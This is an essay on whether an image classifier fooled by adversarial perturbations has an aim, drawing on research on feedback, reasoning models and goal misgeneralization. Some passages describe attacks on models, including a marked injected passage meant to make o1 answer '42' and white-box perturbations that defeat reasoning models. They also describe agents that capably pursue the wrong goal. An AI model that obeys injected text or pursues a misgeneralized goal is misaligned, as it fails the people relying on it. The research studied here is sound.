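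Even if people are less fragile than classifiers, a person could become as fragile without changing her aim. Suppose a woman wears goggles with a camera that amplifies exactly the faint patterns a classifier responds to, so that an altered picture of a panda looks to her like a gibbon. Changing the picture's pixel values by one level now makes her say "gibbon", but she is still trying to name the animal. How easily a system errs depends partly on how the picture is processed before the decision, and this processing can vary a great deal while the aim stays the same. The degree of fragility matters to an engineer and may affect how surprising we find a failure, but it doesn't separate systems with an aim from systems without one.

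### What people do after a mistake

A better objection starts from the fact that the woman can take the goggles off. We learned what people aim at largely from what they do after they first answer, not from counting their errors on single pictures. They look again, carry the picture to the window, measure the lines, ask somebody, and withdraw what they said. This evidence is so good that a few misidentified cats hardly count against it. A bare classifier does none of these things, so we have no such evidence to weigh against its mistakes.

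The objection seems right. The parity argument removes a reason to doubt that classifiers have an aim, but it gives no reason to believe that they have one. Still, the objection doesn't support the claim that fragility shows they have no aim, since a classifier that no attack could fool would not check its answers either.

Even a brief experiment may show signs of people checking their answers. Elsayed and colleagues found that people took longer on average to answer when the picture was adversarial than when it was clean or carried a flipped perturbation, although only two of the comparisons were statistically significant. They suggest that people were less confident because features of both animals were competing. An ordinary classifier does the same amount of computation for every picture. Its closest equivalent to hesitation is spreading probability over several labels, and the classifier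 that labelled the panda a gibbon gave that label a probability of 99.3%.

Veerabadran and colleagues also mention a distinction between competence and performance that Chaz Firestone has applied to such comparisons. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it shows under the conditions of a test. A person who knows spiders from snakes may fail to show it in 63 milliseconds. Likewise, a classifier might retain information about the right label that doesn't appear in its output. Some attacked models recover when random noise is added, which hints at this, but the models don't add the noise themselves.

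### A stage of vision and the person who uses it

The brief-viewing experiments raise another objection. Elsayed and colleagues kept the exposure short to limit feedback within the visual system, which also kept people from exploring the picture with their eyes. The perturbation therefore mostly misled a fast early stage of vision, whereas the aim of naming the animal belongs to the whole person. If a bare classifier is comparable only to that early stage, the parity argument is wrong to compare it with a whole person.

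People still made some errors when given extra time, so the fast stage may not explain all of them. But comparing a classifier with that stage seems fairer than comparing it with a person. The viewer who measures the Müller-Lyer lines and cuts her shelves to equal lengths has an aim, and she uses her visual impression to pursue it, though the impression is misleading and serves that aim badly in this case.

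If that is the right comparison, the classifier's errors are weaker evidence about aims. We wouldn't use the error rate of the first tenth of a second of human vision to decide whether that stage has an aim of its own. It could be perfectly reliable and still be only an instrument of the person, or unreliable and still serve a person with a clear aim. To learn more from behaviour, we would have to put the classifier into a larger system that can look again or think about what it sees, and observe how that system responds when its first impression is wrong.

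### Machines that look again

Researchers have built some of the missing parts. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) proposes a system whose later stages send predictions back to earlier ones, so that it can propose an interpretation, check it and revise it until its parts agree. *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (2020) tested a simpler version on Fashion-MNIST, a set of tiny pictures of clothes. The network repeatedly reconstructs the picture using feedback from its later layers and classifies it again. It withstood attacks better than an ordinary network without training on attacked pictures, and it corrected some of its wrong answers over successive passes.

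Other systems vary the number of passes they make over an image, although neither of the two results described here involved an attacker. A recurrent network in *Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time* (2025) needed 6 passes to reach 60% accuracy on moderately noisy pictures and 13 on the noisiest. *AdaLoop* (2026) describes an image encoder that stops when its answer stops changing. It used more passes on harder problems, even without being given any information about which ones were hard. When it ran for longer than in training, some wrong answers became right at the fourth pass and stayed right. Average accuracy remained roughly flat, so other answers must have gone wrong at about the same rate.

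A machine can also look at several points in a picture, as people do when they move their eyes. *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* (2024) tested a program called FALcon, which starts from many points and widens its view around each. On attacked pictures, some starting points still led to the right label. But the researchers computed those attacks against a different network, and an attacker who targeted FALcon itself might do better.

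Results against stronger attacks are discouraging. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined defences that adjust the picture or the classifier while it is answering. None clearly improved on an ordinary defended classifier, and some made it weaker. *SS-TPT* (2026) compares several newer methods of this general kind for CLIP. An attack cut plain CLIP's average accuracy across ten sets of pictures from 55.8% to 0.8%. The best of four earlier methods raised that to 13.7%, but lost some accuracy on clean pictures.

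### Machines that think for longer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and their makers can let them write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes OpenAI's o1 models harder to attack, without training them on any attacks. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which an attacker tried to make it answer "42". The longer the model reasoned, the less often the attacks succeeded, with success rates tending to zero. There were exceptions, such as when the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer. In that case, a little extra reasoning at first made the attack succeed more often, apparently because the model needed it to work out what the attacker wanted.

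For images, *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) used Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs with perturbations of size 16 that another team had computed to fool Google's Bard. More reasoning helped here too, but it reduced the share of wrong answers only from 46% to 39%. *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found an improvement, but not a substantial one.

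McDonald and colleagues think that reasoning helps only if the model can still interpret the attacked picture reasonably well. They gave five models the Attack-Bard photographs, asking first for an immediate label and then for a description followed by a label. The table shows each model's accuracy with both prompts. The two large models chose from 1,000 labels and the others from 30, so only the changes in accuracy between prompts can be compared across all five.

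| Model | Adversarial training | Clean pictures, without and with reasoning | Attacked pictures, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5%, 82.0% | 38.0%, 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 61.5%, 71.0% | 56.0%, 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 62.0%, 72.5% | 62.0%, 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 63.5%, 68.5% | 27.0%, 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 57.0%, 67.5% | 13.0%, 18.0% |

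Only the two adversarially trained models gained significantly on attacked pictures by the strict test that McDonald and colleagues chose. LLaVA and Qwen would also have passed at the more usual 5% level, so the contrast is weaker than it looks. The attack had no effect on the Delta2 model's accuracy to begin with, so its gain was what reasoning adds on any picture.

The clearest example uses separate models for seeing and reasoning. Three image models each described an attacked photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose a label from each description alone, once after a little reasoning and once after a lot. LLaVA described a colourful abstract representation of a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" both times. FARE described a black duck, and Claude chose "drake" both times. Delta2 described a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude chose "redshank"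 after a little reasoning and "American coot" after a lot.

Claude was in a similar position to the woman in the goggles. As far as its behaviour shows, it was working towards the right label in all three cases, but LLaVA's description no longer contained the information it needed. So extra thinking may fail to correct an error because nothing in the first impression could have corrected it. If extra thinking does help, as it did with the third description, that is some evidence that the thinking was directed at the right label, just as KataGo's better results with more search were evidence that it was trying to win.

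A model that reasons for longer doesn't necessarily look at the image again. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models take in visual information early in their reasoning and then rely mostly on their own text. In one example from McDonald and colleagues, an undefended model produced a long chain of reasoning about an attacked picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The reasoning mentioned the snout four times but described it as absent, and the model gave the wrong label. With an adversarially trained image encoder, the same model produced reasoning that noted the snout 28 times, and it got the label right. *The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs* (2025) found that the reasoning versions of two open models did worse on altered pictures than the versions that answered directly.

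A person who is unsure what a picture shows can also ask someone. McDonald and colleagues gave models similar help: a true statement about the picture, such as that the ball was round, and an instruction to believe it over the image if the two conflicted. An attacker with access to the model's weights then searched for a perturbation that would still produce a wrong answer. Repeating the statement five times raised the number of search steps needed from about 25 to 63 for the Delta2 model, but only from 6 to 7 for LLaVA. In one example, the attack on the Delta2 model succeeded only by making the ball look like a cube.

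Attackers with access to the weights still defeat open reasoning models. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that perturbations cut accuracy on one set of visual questions from 72% to 0.33% for a model that reasons without writing words, and from 42% to 8.67% for a model that reasons in words. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that extra reasoning made models less robust if outsiders could access the intermediate steps.

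### A spider that looks like a snake

Suppose a person and a bare classifier both label a perturbed photograph of a spider "snake". That label alone gives an observer no reason to credit one with an aim and not the other, but the two differ greatly in what they can do next.

| What happens next | The person | The bare classifier | What an observer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The picture stays on the screen | Counts eight legs and says "spider" | Returns the same scores if somebody runs it again | She was trying to name the animal. The classifier had no opportunity to show whether it was. |
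| Somebody says the answer is wrong | Looks for what she missed, or argues | Has no input for the remark | She cares whether her answer fits the picture. About the classifier, nothing. |
| The picture disappears | Asks to see it again | Stops | She wants information she lacks. The classifier cannot ask for any. |
| Somebody adds random noise to the picture | Probably says "spider", if she can still see the legs | May return "spider" | The classifier's error depended on fine detail, but somebody else did the checking. |

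An observer can learn more from the direction of a correction than from the fact that someone made one. Suppose the person had instead been asked to guess what a machine had called the picture. She might start with "spider", notice a snake-like texture along one leg, and change her answer to "snake". Someone who only wanted to finish the session would press the nearer button and never revise anything. A person naming what the picture shows, a person guessing the machine's label and a person trying to finish might all start with the same answer, but an observer could tell them apart by what they looked for and when they stopped looking.

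A program could run the classifier on several crops of the photograph and call a human whenever the labels disagree. The program would catch some mistakes, and we could reasonably say that it aims to get the label right. The classifier itself would not have acquired an aim, because its weights would be the same as before. It would serve the aim of the larger system, as the first stage of vision serves the aims of a person.

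A reasoning model is harder to judge, because the picture and the thinking about it pass through one network. It might write that a snake has no legs and that none are visible, then answer "snake". That looks like a genuine check that failed for lack of information, as it did with the weevil's snout, but a model can also learn to write such sentences because people write them. A better test would let the model enlarge one part of the photograph before answering. If it regularly chose the part where the legs would be, and changed its answer when legs were there, an observer would have much the same evidence about its aim as about the person's.

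## Does the failure show incompetence, and at what?

If a reasoning model misses a spider's legs and answers "snake", most people will call it incompetent rather than aimless. The same word seems to suit the classifier that labelled the panda a gibbon. But calling the classifier incompetent is a stronger claim than it sounds, because we have to say what it is incompetent at, and that already credits it with an objective, or at least a job. We don't call a stone bad at arithmetic, because arithmetic is neither its objective nor its job.

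### Two ways to go wrong in a new situation

In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) distinguishes two ways a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, can fail when its situation changes. Training selects such a system for doing well by the training objective, so we can expect it to do well in situations like those it met in training. In an unfamiliar situation, it may have a capability failure, in which it breaks and achieves nothing in particular, or an objective failure, in which it competently pursues an objective that differs from the intended one but led to the same behaviour in training.

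Suppose two delivery robots start work in a new town and neither gets any parcels to customers. One is stuck in a hedge. The other drives skilfully to the north-east corner of the town, because all its customers in the previous town lived in that corner, and leaves every parcel there. Both robots score zero on parcels delivered. Better driving would help the first robot, but the second would still go to the wrong corner.

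Mikulik therefore proposes two axes for robustness, one for capabilities and one for alignment with the intended objective. More robustness is then not always better, since we might prefer a system that gets confused to one that stays competent at the wrong thing. He concedes that neither axis has an obvious measure, whereas a drop in performance is easy to measure. Robust accuracy measures only such a drop, so it falls when the classifier labels the altered panda a gibbon, whatever the cause.

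### An argument about the panda

A reader of Mikulik's post asked for an example of a capability failure that was not also an objective failure. Another commenter offered the misclassified panda, arguing that a classifier contains no optimiser and so can only have a capability problem. Someone then asked why this was not an objective failure, if we think of the objective as classifying pandas accurately.

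The commenter who gave the panda example argued by elimination, but overlooked the possibility that a system with no optimiser might have no objective at all. A system with no objective can't be pursuing the wrong one or pursuing the right one badly. It can still fail its users, as a road map with a misplaced bridge can mislead a driver even though the map has no aim. The elimination also assumes that only an optimiser can have an objective. That is true of mesa-optimisers by definition, but a system can have a behavioural objective without an optimiser, as long as ascribing that objective predicts what the system does.

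Classifying pandas correctly may be the classifier's own objective or just the one its designers wanted it to have. If it is the classifier's own, then calling a panda a gibbon is incompetence at it, and the failure is one of capability. If it is just what the designers wanted, the error is an objective failure in Mikulik's sense only if the classifier pursues some other objective, which we would still have to find.

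One commenter treated the panda as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once somebody optimises for it. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss on ordinary pictures, relying on non-robust features helps to lower it, and nothing in the loss discourages this. On this view, the fault lies in what the designers chose to minimise. The same commenter suggested a clearer example of a capability failure, a robot that plans by searching and does badly in new surroundings because the search is too hard for it. We know that robot's aim because somebody wrote a reward function into its program, which nobody did for the finished classifier.

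One commenter proposed a way to measure the capability axis separately. Researchers would infer a reward function from how a system behaves in the new situation, then train a fresh system to do equally well by that reward and count the training steps it needed. This might work for a robot. For a classifier under attack, the inferred reward might be just "return exactly these labels", and a fresh system could take a very long time to learn an arbitrary list. A table of random labels would then count as highly capable.

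### A change of wording

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents that stay skilful in new surroundings but go to the wrong place. In the June 2021 version of the paper, they called adversarial examples a well-known kind of capability failure. In the later version, they say that capability and goal failures are hard to separate in supervised learning, where a system learns from examples with correct answers, as image classifiers do. They illustrate this by asking whether adversarial examples are bugs or features, a reference to the title of a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues.

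The later wording seems better. Langosco and colleagues explain that in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding what it rewards. An agent in a video game has to jump over pits and dodge enemies to get anywhere. If it clears every pit but stops in the wrong place, it has shown that it can jump, and we can ask separately where it was trying to go. A classifier only returns a single label, so that label has to serve as evidence of both its capabilities and its goals.

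Even in 2021, Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that a better way of sorting failures might replace theirs. The distinction also matters less for a classifier, which can only return a label, than for an agent, which can steer itself into very bad situations by capably pursuing the wrong goal.

### What a little tuning would tell us

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines capability in a way that can apply to classifiers too. A model is capable of a task in some setting if people can tune it to do the task well there more quickly than they could train a model from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording the model's instructions or training it a little more on a small set of examples. The model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the task well without any tuning.

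A failure is then an objective failure if, in the new setting, the model is still capable of the intended task but its behaviour fits some other goal instead of the intended one. Shah and colleagues call the definition of capability provisional. They don't require the model to represent a goal or want to pursue it.

In their main example, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it follows a partner that knows the order. When they replaced the partner with one that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it deftly past every obstacle and kept losing points, even though it could observe the losses. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. They count following the bad partner as an objective failure and getting stuck as a capability failure.

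For the panda classifier, the intended task is to give the label a person would give, the setting is photographs under attack at some perturbation size, and the tuning is adversarial training that begins from the existing weights. We could then compute

$$r = \frac{\text{training needed to reach a target accuracy from the existing weights}}{\text{training needed to reach it from random weights}}.$$

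Suppose, for illustration, that the existing classifier needs 2 million attacked pictures and a new one needs 100 million. The ratio is 0.02, and we would say the existing classifier had the capability all along. If it needed 90 million, the ratio would be 0.9, and we would say it did not. Shah and colleagues give no cutoff.

Light adversarial training recovered more than half of the accuracy that LLaVA lost under attack, which is some evidence that the original model already had much of what it needed. But the definition requires the tuned model to do the task *well*, and even the best defended ImageNet classifier still mislabels many attacked photographs. The answer may also depend on the perturbation size, so the same classifier could be capable at a size of 1 and incapable at 8.

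A low ratio could also mean only that the network already had useful parts, which the tuning put together. A network that has learned to sort holiday photographs already responds to edges and textures, so it may be quicker to tune for finding tumours in X-rays than a network with random weights. But we wouldn't say that it could diagnose cancer all along.

Shah and colleagues run into this difficulty in an example about booking flights. Their assistant scores each flight by its cost, its number of stops and whether it involves flying at night, with one weight for each. They say that what counts as quick tuning is a thorny question, and settle it by allowing any change to the three weights. The assistant is then capable of choosing the most expensive flight, which only requires changing the weight on cost, but not the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature for that.

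Engineers could do much the same with a classifier by freezing every layer except the last and retraining only that one on attacked pictures. If the classifier then labeled the pictures correctly, the earlier layers must have kept the information that distinguishes an altered panda from a gibbon, and the last layer had been weighing it badly. If the labels were still wrong, the earlier layers had probably lost that information or kept it in a form the last layer could not use, and it would be fair to say that the classifier lacked the capability.

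Passing such a test would not be enough to make the gibbon label an objective failure, because the classifier's behaviour must also fit another goal. Shah and colleagues want that goal to be a non-trivial task on which the model does nearly as well as possible. They find such goals in some image classifiers. In one experiment by other researchers, every training picture of a wolf had snow in it, and the classifier learned to call an animal a wolf if the picture had snow and a husky if it didn't. Shah and colleagues suggest seeing its goal as detecting snow. For the classifier that mislabels the altered panda, the obvious candidate is detecting non-robust features.

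### One set of labels, several explanations

Someone might hope to settle the matter by watching the classifier on more and more pictures. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this cannot work without further assumptions. They were asking how a machine could learn what people want by observing what they do. Because people make mistakes, the machine has to infer two things at once. One is a reward function $R$, which gives a number for how good each action is in each situation. The other is a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all the person's biases and blunders. Together they must produce the observed behaviour, or policy, $\pi$:

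$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true, namely the one that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. More observation doesn't help identify the reward function, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the policy completely.

In the simple case of a classifier, each picture is a situation and each label is an action. Each of the four pairs in the table produces "panda" for the original photograph and "gibbon" for the altered one.

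| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best label, except when an attack throws it off | 1 for the label a person would give, 0 for any other | The classifier has our aim and pursues it badly |
| Always picks the label with the highest reward | 1 for "panda" on the original and "gibbon" on the altered picture, 0 for anything else | It has a different aim and pursues it perfectly |
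| A fixed mapping from pictures to labels that ignores the reward | 0 for everything | It has no aim |
| Always picks the label with the lowest reward | −1 for "panda" on the original and "gibbon" on the altered picture, 0 for anything else | It has an aim and always does the worst it can |

The top three rows are the three readings of the failure that the discussion began with. The last row is silly, but it fits the labels just as well. Someone who says that the classifier tried to name the animal and got it wrong has chosen the top row, though the labels don't require that choice.

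Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, as Armstrong and Mindermann show. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all the classifier's labels takes up 20 megabytes, another invented figure. "Run this program and ignore the reward" is only a few bytes longer, and so is "give a reward of 1 to whatever label this program returns, then pick the label with the highest reward". No other planner and reward function that fit the labels can be much shorter, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces the labels.

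So the top row can't be simpler by more than a few bytes, and it is probably more complex. Its description would have to include the labels people would give even to pictures the classifier labels differently, and the classifier's own labels don't contain that information. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about human biases, though they argue for it rather than prove it. The result also depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, since anyone can rig a language to make their favourite explanation short.

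In the 2021 version of their paper, Langosco and colleagues rule out objectives that merely restate what a system does. This rule excludes the second row as it stands, but not an objective such as "report the strongest pattern in the picture", which also applies to pictures nobody has tried yet. The rule is sensible, but it is also what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about what counts as a plausible reward or a roughly rational planner. Nobody can deduce such a belief from observation alone.

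### Evidence other than the labels

Commenters on Mikulik's post raised the same problem. If we assume that a bad planner is perfect, we will infer the wrong reward function from its behaviour. One commenter asked what use two axes are if nobody can split a policy into a planner and a reward. The reply was that Armstrong and Mindermann rule out only the naive way of splitting it, and that in practice "we have additional information all the time". People can often tell incompetence from ill will, and researchers can experiment with fine-tuning or prompting.

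This is a good reply, and Armstrong and Mindermann could accept most of it. They note that people constantly judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and often agree. They infer that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn by observation. If a host serves burnt toast, his guests don't need an experiment to assume that he didn't want it burnt.

For some machines, the additional information answers the question. In KataGo, for example, anyone can find the estimate of the chance of winning and trace how the search uses it. The theorem doesn't cover such evidence, because it concerns only what a system does, not how it does it.

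Inspecting the internals of an ordinary classifier helps less in identifying its objective. The classifier picks the label with the highest score, which looks exactly like perfect planning with the scores as the reward. By that standard it can never make a mistake, so the scores can't be the objective we have in mind when we call it incompetent.

Fine-tuning is useful evidence, but it also needs interpreting. If the classifier labels the altered picture "panda" after some adversarial training, the training may have repaired a poor planner, or it may have replaced a reward for faint patterns with a reward for visible animals. The tuned classifier's new policy fits as many planners and rewards as the old one did. To conclude that the classifier already aimed to label the picture "panda" but couldn't, we need a further assumption, for example that a small amount of training changes skills more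 readily than objectives. That may be true of some systems, but someone would have to show that it is true of this one.

### By whose standard is it a mistake?

The argument so far has assumed that "gibbon" is the wrong answer. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett 1988) gives a well-known example of how the standard for a wrong answer can change. A drinks machine built in the United States accepts quarters. It also accepts Panamanian quarter-balboas by mistake, because they have the same effect on its coin detector. Somebody then ships the machine to Panama to sell drinks for quarter-balboas. Accepting a quarter-balboa is now correct and accepting a US quarter is a mistake, although the mechanism has not changed.

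The same output from a classifier can be wrong for one job and right for another. Suppose a zoo publishes photographs of its pandas, and a security officer uses the classifier to detect tampering, with an alarm that goes off whenever it returns any label other than "panda". If someone uploads a panda photograph altered so that the classifier labels it "gibbon", that label is the right response. If "incompetent" means bad at the job somebody gave it, the classifier can become competent just by being given a different job. Calling it incompetent in this sense therefore doesn't show whether it has an aim of its own.

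Dennett thinks the same is true of people, with natural selection in place of the designer. The philosophers Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander also look to a system's history for what counts as an error, but they disagree about what that history determines.

Dretske discussed bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets guide them down along the Earth's magnetic field, away from the oxygen in surface water, which would kill them. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may swim up and die. Whether this counts as an error by the magnets depends on their function. They failed if their function is to indicate water without oxygen, but worked correctly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske thought that learning could do more to fix a function, since through learning an inner signal comes to control behaviour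 because of what it indicates.

That suits a classifier, since training gives its inner signals control over the label because they correlated with the right label in the sample. But the ambiguity returns. Suppose a signal responds to a faint pattern that was common in the training photographs of gibbons. Training kept the signal because it correlated with gibbons, and equally because it detected the pattern. Its response to the altered panda is therefore an error if it represents gibbons but correct if it represents the pattern.

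Millikan and Neander disagree about a similar case. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things and will swallow a lead pellet rolled past them. For Millikan, what a signal means depends on what its user needs. The frog's stomach benefits only if the thing is food, so the signal means food, and it is false when a pellet triggers it, even though every part of the frog works properly. By the same reasoning, a program that uses labels to sort photographs by animal sorts correctly only if "gibbon" is applied to gibbons, so that label is false when applied to the altered panda.

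According to Neander, the function of the frog's detector is to pick out small, dark, moving things, and it did so. A real error would require a fault in the frog, such as damage that made it snap at something large and still. If the panda classifier responded to a pattern that training had shaped it to respond to, nothing in it malfunctioned either, even though its designers had not meant it to detect that pattern.

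Even if we could choose between these accounts, we would learn only the classifier's function, and something can have a function without having an aim. A heart's function is to pump blood, and a weak heart does this badly, but the heart isn't trying to pump. In the same sense, the classifier is bad at its job, and someone who thinks it has no aim can call it incompetent without contradiction.

### Consistent errors and random ones

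Looking at how consistent a system's errors are might seem to avoid the choice of standard. We would expect a system that pursues a different objective to make the same kind of error every time, and one that is merely confused to make errors of all kinds. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) built a measure on this idea in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They divide a model's error on a task into bias, the tendency to give one particular wrong answer, and variance, the inconsistency between attempts. They interpret failures that come mostly from bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong objective.

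To calculate this for cross-entropy loss, we run the model several times on one question, average the logarithms of its probabilities and rescale the result into probabilities again. The loss of this average answer is the bias part of the error. The rest of the average loss is the variance part, and

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance part}}{\text{bias part} + \text{variance part}}.$$

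Suppose there are two labels and the right one is "panda". A model that gives "panda" a probability of 0.9 on one run and 0.1 on the next has an average loss of 1.20. Its average answer is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.69. The remaining 0.51 is variance, so the error-incoherence is 42%. A model that gives "panda" 0.1 on both runs has a loss of 2.30 and an error-incoherence of zero.

Hägele and colleagues tested language models, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Variance accounted for a larger share of the models' errors when they reasoned longer or took more actions. This was true even when comparing shorter and longer attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. In one model family, larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions.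 On the hardest questions they tended to be less consistent, though that trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a curved surface step by step. Larger networks had much less bias but only somewhat less variance. The researchers take this to mean that the networks learned the right objective faster than the ability to keep to it over many steps, a conclusion they could draw because they had chosen the objective themselves.

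None of these experiments involved an image classifier, and the measure gives an odd result when applied to one. An ordinary classifier returns the same scores for the same picture every time. Its variance is zero, so all its errors are bias, and the proposed interpretation would make every mistake a consistent pursuit of the wrong objective. The same would be true of a function that always answers "cat" and of a table of labels filled in by rolling dice.

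We could add randomness, but the split between bias and variance would then depend on which kind we added. Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by retraining a model several times. Separately trained classifiers often give an adversarial picture the same wrong label, so this method would count much of the error as bias. If we instead added random noise to the adversarial picture, some models would recover the right label on some runs, and more of the error would count as variance.

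An attacker can also make a classifier's errors consistent by targeting the same label every time. That consistency comes from the attacker's objective, so we learn little from it about whether the classifier has one.

Systems that have the right aim often make consistent errors. People consistently misjudge the direction in which a thin, faint rhombus is moving, though they are doing their best to get it right. Variable errors don't imply that a system has no aim either. A poor darts player's throws land all around the bullseye, but anyone watching can tell that he is aiming at it.

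Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that bias exists only relative to a target, and they chose tasks with clear right answers for that reason. They also divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the designers intended. They think the second part was negligible in their own tasks. With the panda, it may account for most of the bias, as the commenter who mentioned Goodhart's law suggested, but the measure of error-incoherence doesn't separate the two parts.

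The measure would be more useful for a reasoning model that looks at an attacked picture and answers many times. If it answered "gibbon", "bear", "lemur" and "panda" on different runs, a steady rival objective would explain its errors poorly. Averaging its answers might also help, since Hägele and colleagues found that averaging cut variance in proportion to the number of attempts and left bias unchanged. If it answered "gibbon" every time, it might have a rival objective, or it might be reasoning sensibly towards the right label from a first impression that no longer contained that label, as Claude did when it received a description of a swimmer in place of a water bird.

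## Could the classifier be succeeding at a different objective?

If the classifier has a different objective, it may have correctly detected something when it labelled the altered panda "gibbon". It most likely detected a non-robust feature, a faint pattern that usually indicates a gibbon.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues developed and tested this idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They claim that classifiers are fragile because they respond to patterns that predict the label well even on new photographs.

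### Useful features and fragile ones

Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" for any function $f$ that turns a picture $x$ into a number, such as how furry the picture looks. Suppose there are two labels, with $y = +1$ for "panda" and $y = -1$ for "gibbon", and that we scale each feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over all photographs. A feature's usefulness is how closely it goes with the label,

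$$\rho(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over photographs. Its robust usefulness is what remains after an attacker has added the most damaging perturbation $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta$:

$$\gamma(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big].$$

A feature is robust if $\gamma$ is above zero. It is useful but non-robust if $\rho$ is clearly above zero and $\gamma$ is below zero, which means a small perturbation can make the feature point to the wrong animal.

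In an example with invented numbers, a feature that measures dark eye patches averages 0.8 for pandas and −0.8 for gibbons, and an attacker can shift it by up to 0.1. Its usefulness is 0.8, and its robust usefulness is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. A feature that measures a faint texture averages 0.3 for pandas and −0.3 for gibbons, but the attacker can shift it by up to 2, because many tiny pixel changes add up. Its usefulness is 0.3, and its robust usefulness is 0.3 − 2 = −1.7.

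Textures that are weak evidence individually can be very accurate in combination. If both features follow bell curves, the eye patches alone give the right label 91% of the time and the texture alone only 62%. But a classifier that adds up 100 such textures, each independent of the others, is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only on ordinary photographs will therefore rely heavily on the textures.

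Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objects that every set of pictures has non-robust features by this definition. For any robust feature, we can write down another function that agrees with it on all ordinary photographs and gives the opposite output on slightly altered ones. So we can't learn anything about real classifiers from the definition alone, and the case for the theory depends on experiments.

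### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues wanted to know whether faint patterns alone could teach a network to recognise ordinary pictures. Their main experiment had five steps:

1. They trained a network in the usual way on CIFAR-10, the set of tiny pictures with ten labels.
2. For each training picture, they chose a new label and computed a perturbation that made the network return it. The L2 budget was 0.5, or about 2.3 brightness levels per value if the attacker spreads it evenly.
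3. They replaced the picture's correct label with the new one, so that a person might see a horse with the label "cat".
4. They trained a second network from random weights on nothing but these pictures.
5. They tested the second network on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

In one version they chose each new label at random. In another they used the next label on the list, so every bird became a "cat" and every cat a "deer". They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a set of animal photographs sorted into nine groups. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

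| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

When the labels were random, the object visible in each picture gave no clue to its label, so the second network had to learn from the perturbations. It still labelled 63.3% of the unperturbed CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, while guessing would score 10%. The patterns in the perturbations must therefore also occur in ordinary pictures, where they correlate with the right labels, so the second network did not learn only the quirks of the first.

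The version with shifted labels is a harder test, because in training the visible animal predicts the label perfectly. A network that went by what people see would call every ordinary cat a "deer" and score zero. On ordinary pictures, the second network gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label 16.2%. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations against an adversarially trained network, which is not easily swayed by faint patterns. The second network then gave the correct label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5%, because it had no faint patterns that strongly predicted the label and had learned from the visible animals instead.

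Dogs make up 118 of the 203 original categories behind Restricted ImageNet's nine groups, so always answering "dog" would score about 58% if the test pictures keep those proportions. However, neither relabelled set would have done much to bias a network towards "dog".

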